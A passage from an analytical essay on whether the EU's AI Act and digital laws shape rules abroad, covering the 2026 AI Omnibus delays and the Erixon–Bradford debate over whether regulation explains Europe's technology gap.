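Some of the closest parallels to the EU's rules for general-purpose models are in the United States, whose federal government opposes such regulation. The EU requires developers to document these models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also test for serious risks, reduce them and track serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring annual independent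 audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws resemble the EU's in substance and came later, but that doesn't show that the states copied the EU. Leading AI companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so legislators on both sides of the Atlantic could have turned the same promises into law. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The states also left out the high-risk classes that make up most of the EU's Act. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI is a better candidate for EU influence. American lawyers linked it to the EU's approach, though the state later postponed its start.

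It would be more convincing to show that a legislator worked from the EU's text, or that companies lobbied for a matching rule because they already complied with the European one. OpenAI did something like the latter in August 2025, when it asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with the state's requirements. This is close to the mechanism Bradford described, but OpenAI hoped to avoid a second set of rules, not to impose the first on its competitors.

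### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU revised the AI Act while other governments were deciding whether to follow it. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The main dates come from EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's adoption, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

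| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A national "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
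| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The rest of the Act kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. Under the Omnibus, AI that merely assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, which keeps some industrial software out of the high-risk class. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. The Act no longer directly covers machinery, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements for it under the separate machinery law. This partly meets Siemens's complaint, although Busch had doubted that the new rules would make things much simpler.

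Erixon was largely right about what a pause would achieve. Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026) calls most of the changes cosmetic and adds detail that Erixon's post lacked. European standards bodies are still writing the standards that companies are supposed to follow, and a single standard has to serve fields as different as health care and policing. Few of the bodies that certify products are qualified to assess them under several EU laws at once. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard didn't exist may still be waiting for it in December 2027. The companion proposals to amend the GDPR and the Data Act, which come closer to the broad review Erixon wanted, were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

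But the revision is weaker support for his claim that the Act damages Europe's economy. Lawmakers can delay a law because it does harm, but also because nobody is ready for it or powerful people dislike it. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, points to American tariff threats, pressure from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and support for deregulation in Poland and Denmark. It cites an estimate that the digital industry now spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* had already raised the question in 2025 of whether American deregulation was leading the EU to deregulate too. The EU's retreat was also only partial. It kept the rules for general-purpose models in place, although Mazzini had wanted to halt them, and gave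 the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise AI systems built on such models.

Civil-society groups opposed the Omnibus for different reasons. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, urged Parliament to reject it in *AI Omnibus deal*, warning that EU digital law would remain "permanently open to pressure whenever safeguards become inconvenient". The Good Lobby (2026) suggested that a law meant to simplify the rules may have made them even more complicated. Erixon would probably agree with the second complaint, though he wants fewer restrictions and these groups want stronger safeguards.

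EDRi's objection also matters for the Act's influence abroad. A company has less reason to redesign its products worldwide around a European rule if it expects the EU to postpone or soften that rule. Foreign governments also have a reason to wait, because they can't see how most of the high-risk rules work in practice until December 2027.

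## Whether rules can make up for weak technology

Erixon also argues that leadership in regulation can't replace leadership in technology, and that EU rules make Europe's technology weaker. This objection would stand even if every country copied the AI Act. A government can regulate search engines without having a single company able to build one, and it gains no engineers or start-ups when other governments adopt its rule. Erixon's first claim is therefore easy to accept, but it is much harder to settle whether the rules do damage.

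### Autonomy as technological capability

In 2020 some European politicians, mainly in France and Germany, were calling for "technology sovereignty", which could mean anything from stronger privacy rules to a European cloud. In *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, Bauer and Erixon (2020) replied that a region's ability to shape its future depends on how well its economy performs. They wrote that Europe had to lead in innovation and "not just" in regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association for technology companies, supported the study.

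Bauer and Erixon pointed to the first months of the pandemic, when established European and global services for payments, cloud computing and streaming kept working while a few national and EU-made alternatives failed. They accepted that regulation could give the EU influence, but argued that as Europe's share of the world economy shrank, the EU would need its own innovative companies and domestic rules good enough that others would want to follow them. They thought Brussels could not set world standards for technology alone and should work with the United States and other rich democracies. They also wanted a deeper single market, in which companies could grow across national borders.

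A year later, Erixon defined strategic autonomy as the capacity to understand, access, use and develop new technologies. By this definition, which doesn't include ownership, a hospital that uses American software well is more autonomous than one that waits for a poor European substitute. Erixon's own example was the Commission's worry that Europe imported too many active ingredients for drugs. Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, wanted more local supply. Drug companies answered that they had moved this low-value work abroad to free money for better uses, so bringing it back would leave less for biotechnology.

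Erixon proposed a five-part programme. Europe should make its economy more dynamic to attract investors and skilled people, and build alliances with the United States and other market democracies. It should trade more with Asia, perhaps by joining the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. It should respond to Chinese trade barriers with similar ones and depend less on Russian energy. Finally, it should put more effort into international institutions. Only the call for dynamism is directly about technology, and it is closer to a goal than a policy.

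He was more specific about Europe's weaknesses. The EU needed to spend almost €110 billion more a year on research to reach its target of 3 per cent of GDP. No EU university was in the top 25 of the world ranking he used. In 2019, 267 engineers of certain types moved to Sweden and 501 left. EU digital law did not directly cause these problems, and repealing the DMA would not solve them.

Erixon's definition of capability includes access, so it also allows a defence of regulation. Much of the DMA concerns access, since it makes gatekeepers open some features and data to other companies. The law raises European capability in Erixon's sense if it lets a Finnish start-up use iPhone functions that Apple once kept for itself, but lowers it if Apple withholds those functions from Europe instead.

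### How rules could do harm

Erixon and colleagues set out the economics of such harm in their 2022 paper. They complained that the Commission's impact assessments, the forecasts it publishes alongside proposed laws, treated gains and losses unevenly. For the DMA, the Commission included dynamic gains from stronger competition but counted only the direct costs of compliance. For the DSA, it predicted a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP and no indirect costs.

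A count of compliance costs leaves out the losses of traders whom a marketplace drops to avoid those costs. Suppose a marketplace must spend €40 to verify each trader but expects to earn only €25 from each of its smallest ones. It will drop them and spend nothing on verifying them, so the count will not include any loss, even though these traders have lost their customers. Erixon and colleagues expected the DSA's checks on traders to have roughly this effect.

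Erixon and colleagues start their wider argument with a country's "endowments", which in a digital economy include data, skills and software know-how. Endowments give companies advantages in certain products, and those advantages shape trade, investment and the growth of new firms. A rule that restricts an endowment therefore affects everything that depends on it. For example, the DMA limits how gatekeepers combine data from different services, and data are often more useful when combined. Small companies suffer more when rules make it costly or risky to buy data, cloud computing and advertising from others, because they can't keep most of what they need in-house as large companies can. Erixon and colleagues thought small countries would also suffer more than large ones, and sorted 18 EU members into three groups.

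| Group | Countries | Digital economy | Expected effect of the new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Sweden | Strong in data, digital services and fast-growing firms | Greatest loss of competitiveness in digital services |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Croatia, Czech Republic, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | Many young, small firms that mostly use technology from elsewhere | Small firms lose access to platforms and customers |
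| The "EU6" | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Spain | Mostly larger economies, stronger in manufacturing | Some costs, but also gains as business shifts to large firms and countries |

The groups differ on several measures. Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Ireland had between 57 and 90 data suppliers per 100,000 people, while France had 20. Sweden's digital service companies spent 3.6 per cent of their value added on research, about three times the German and Italian shares. In Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark, work on apps made up between 1.6 and 2.2 per cent of all jobs, compared with an EU average of 0.84 per cent.

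The effects in the last column are inferences, because none of the three laws applied yet. Erixon and his colleagues ranked the groups by how much each seemed to have at stake, and did not estimate a total loss. They cited earlier research in which countries with tighter digital rules tended to adopt less digital technology, but even their own charts don't fit this pattern closely. In an OECD index they reproduce, Ireland and Sweden restrict trade in digital services more than Italy, France and Spain do, yet digital services make up a larger share of Irish and Swedish trade. The paper is convincing about the gap in the Commission's method, but gives little idea of how large the missing costs are.

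### A technology problem

By 2026 Erixon was blaming EU rules more directly. *Europe's competitiveness problem is a technology problem* (Erixon and Guinea, 2026) argued that politicians worried too much about the shrinking share of manufacturing. By 2021 the United States was spending 77 per cent more than the EU on research and development. European industry roughly kept pace, so nearly all the difference in corporate research was in services. Services accounted for 43.5 per cent of corporate research in the United States in 2023 and 15.3 per cent in the EU. Software and programming made up over 34 per cent of American business research but barely 6 per cent of Europe's.

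The gap in AI investment is wider still. American private investors put more than $110 billion into AI in 2024, compared with $13 billion in what Erixon and Guinea call the EU's "top-performing member states". The comparison overstates the gap somewhat because it leaves out the other member states, but they are very unlikely to have invested enough to make up the $97 billion difference.

Erixon and Guinea wrote that regulation makes Europe's lag worse, and named the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act as the most damaging laws. In their view, the GDPR left Europe with outdated uses of data, and the DMA mainly led companies to hold back new services. They did not separate the effects of these laws from other causes of the lag. Their research figures can't separate them either, because the figures partly reflect the lag itself. A country that is home to Google, Microsoft and Meta will do more software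 research than one without such companies.

### The Digital Markets Act at home

The DMA offers a better test because gatekeepers have had to comply with it since March 2024. In its 2025 consumer study, ECIPE reported that people in the EU, especially in Central and Eastern Europe, had seen little sign of cheaper or better services. Many reported more friction online, and most still relied on a few companies such as Google, Meta and Apple. In its press release, ECIPE (2025) stressed that 80 per cent of consumers were unfamiliar with the DMA, and recommended either repealing the law or dropping obligations that brought no measurable benefit.

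Familiarity with a competition law is a poor measure of its success, because people can benefit from one they have never heard of. The finding that habits hardly changed matters more. But even a perfect survey of this kind would miss the dynamic costs Erixon worries about, since consumers can't describe a service that nobody launched in their country. It would also miss future competitors that the law might help.

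Evidence on what people choose is mixed. In *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*, Radic (2026) cites Mozilla's report that people had picked its Firefox browser more than six million times on the choice screens the DMA requires. Mozilla estimated that the law had raised daily use of Firefox on European iPhones by 113 per cent. By contrast, fewer than 1 per cent of Meta's users chose its paid, ad-free subscription. Radic accuses the law's supporters of respecting consumer choice only when they like the result. This is partly fair, but picking a browser is free, and many people who dislike targeted advertising won't pay to avoid it. The Firefox figures show that a rule can change behaviour, though doubling a small user base may not threaten Apple or Google much.

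Erixon's own recommendation is milder than ECIPE's. In April 2026 he wrote that the DMA did not necessarily need reforming, but that its enforcement needed an overhaul. He wanted higher standards of evidence, better coordination with privacy and cybersecurity rules, and more pragmatism about making rival products work together. He also cited a suggestion by colleagues that the EU follow Japan in judging conduct by its effects. This seems to conflict with his March column, which listed the DMA among Europe's three most damaging digital laws. Both positions can hold if most of the damage came from enforcement, but then the DMA's record is a stronger argument for enforcing such laws differently than for not having them.

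The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. The law and economics centre ICLE quotes the review's conclusions that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and "does not need to be revised" in *Commission's DMA Review 'Marks Its Own Homework', Ignores Costs to Europeans* (2026). ICLE's Dirk Auer objected that the Commission had written the rules and chosen their targets, and was now judging the outcome. ICLE has also argued that the Commission's assessments still overlook costs to businesses that depend on regulated platforms. Erixon and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2022.

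Auer is right that the Commission has an interest in the verdict. An independent evaluation could compare launch dates inside and outside the EU for each of the 23 services that the DMA covers (Howell, 2026, *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*). It would also have to count the new products that smaller companies built because the law gave them access. Despite their differences, neither Erixon nor the Commission thinks the text of the DMA has to change.

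### Bradford's explanation

Bradford has answered the general argument that regulation explains Europe's weakness in technology, though not Erixon's version of it. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she accepts that the weakness is real. European companies make up less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies make up 73 per cent. But she argues that the gap comes mainly from four features of the European economy other than regulation.

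One is the fragmented digital market. A company that expands across the EU meets 24 official languages, different tax procedures and national laws that differ even where the EU has tried to harmonise them. In 2015 only 4 per cent of the digital services people used in the EU came from another member state. A founder of the ticketing company Billetto complained that a start-up in Denmark has a home market half the size of London.

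European companies also find it harder to raise money. They have relied more on banks, which are reluctant to fund risky start-ups, whereas American pension funds and universities put large sums into venture capital. By some estimates, the money going into American venture funds rose tenfold in the early 1980s, after the government let pension funds take more risk. Bradford writes that Europeans can usually find money to start a company but struggle to raise the larger sums needed later.

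Her third cause is harsh bankruptcy law. Founders often begin with their own savings and loans, so a failed company can leave them personally insolvent. John Armour compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and found that tougher personal insolvency laws discourage people from starting risky businesses and make it harder to try again.

Finally, Europe attracts too little foreign talent. In a 2018 study that Bradford cites, 55 per cent of America's billion-dollar companies had at least one immigrant founder. A shorter version of her argument on ProMarket adds that rigid labour markets make it harder for skilled people to move within the EU.

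She concedes that other causes may matter and that the effect of each is hard to measure. She also accepts some of the case against the GDPR. Many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and other research suggests that it made data more expensive for young AI companies and may have strengthened the largest firms. She doubts that every lost app was a lost innovation, since some were probably copies, but she and Erixon largely agree about the burden on small companies.

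Bradford adds that strict rules can prompt companies to invent something better. When Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them, Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year while Apple's advertising revenue rose. The example is odd because, as she acknowledges, privacy was also part of Apple's business strategy. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) gives a more useful account, in which rules favour innovation most when they set ambitious aims and let firms decide how to meet them. Very strict rules can drive away investment, and very weak ones can impose costs without changing what firms do.

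### Testing the two explanations

Bradford's best evidence is that Europe produced no equivalent of Google or Facebook even when its rules were permissive. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and the EU hardly regulated digital companies before 2010, when the Commission opened its first competition investigation into Google. The EU's 2000 law on online services protected platforms from liability in much the same way as American law, and its 1995 privacy law was milder than the GDPR.

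This isn't quite decisive. The legal scholar Anupam Chander, whose work Bradford discusses, argues that stricter privacy and liability rules were already holding back European internet start-ups. But it is hard to blame the GDPR, and impossible to blame the DMA, for a gap that opened long before either existed. Erixon and Guinea themselves write that evidence of Europe's lag has been accumulating for decades.

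The same is true of AI. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, only about 7 per cent of EU firms used AI, according to the paper by Erixon and colleagues. A year later Erixon cited an estimate that Europe received 7 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI, against 80 per cent for the United States and China together. The Act didn't create the shortage, though it may have made matters worse since, as Erixon's tally of departing companies is meant to show.

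The timing doesn't rule out later harm, however. A law may slow a region's recovery from a weakness the law did not cause, and that would be enough to support Erixon's argument. The evidence on investment is mixed. Research that Bradford cites links the GDPR to lower venture investment in the short run. But American venture investment in Europe tripled between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion, about three years after the GDPR began to apply. The boom shows that the GDPR didn't keep American investors away, but it doesn't show that the law was harmless, because investors were spending freely worldwide at the time.

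Comparisons within Europe pose a problem for both Erixon and Bradford. The GDPR applies in Sweden and Ireland as fully as in Italy, so it can't explain why the northern countries do so much better. Bradford has a similar problem with bankruptcy. The OECD study she cites put Sweden among the countries where business failure costs founders most, and Turkey among those where it costs them least. Yet Sweden is one of the strongest digital economies in Erixon's comparison. Perhaps strict privacy rules and harsh bankruptcy laws don't stop a small country from building a good technology sector, but matter more when a company tries to become very large.

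Erixon's and Bradford's lists of causes overlap a good deal. Both want a real single market and more skilled people, and both think Europe invests too little in new technology. Erixon puts more weight on research budgets and universities, and Bradford more on bankruptcy law and venture capital, although she also says American defence spending paid for the early internet.

Bradford and Erixon disagree about how EU-wide laws affect the single market. Bradford argues that without the GDPR and similar laws, companies would face 27 sets of national rules. Erixon has conceded that common rules can reduce this friction. Her argument supports having one law for the whole EU, but it doesn't show how strict that law should be. A simpler GDPR that applied the same way everywhere would also spare companies the 27 sets of rules, and would probably cost small firms less.
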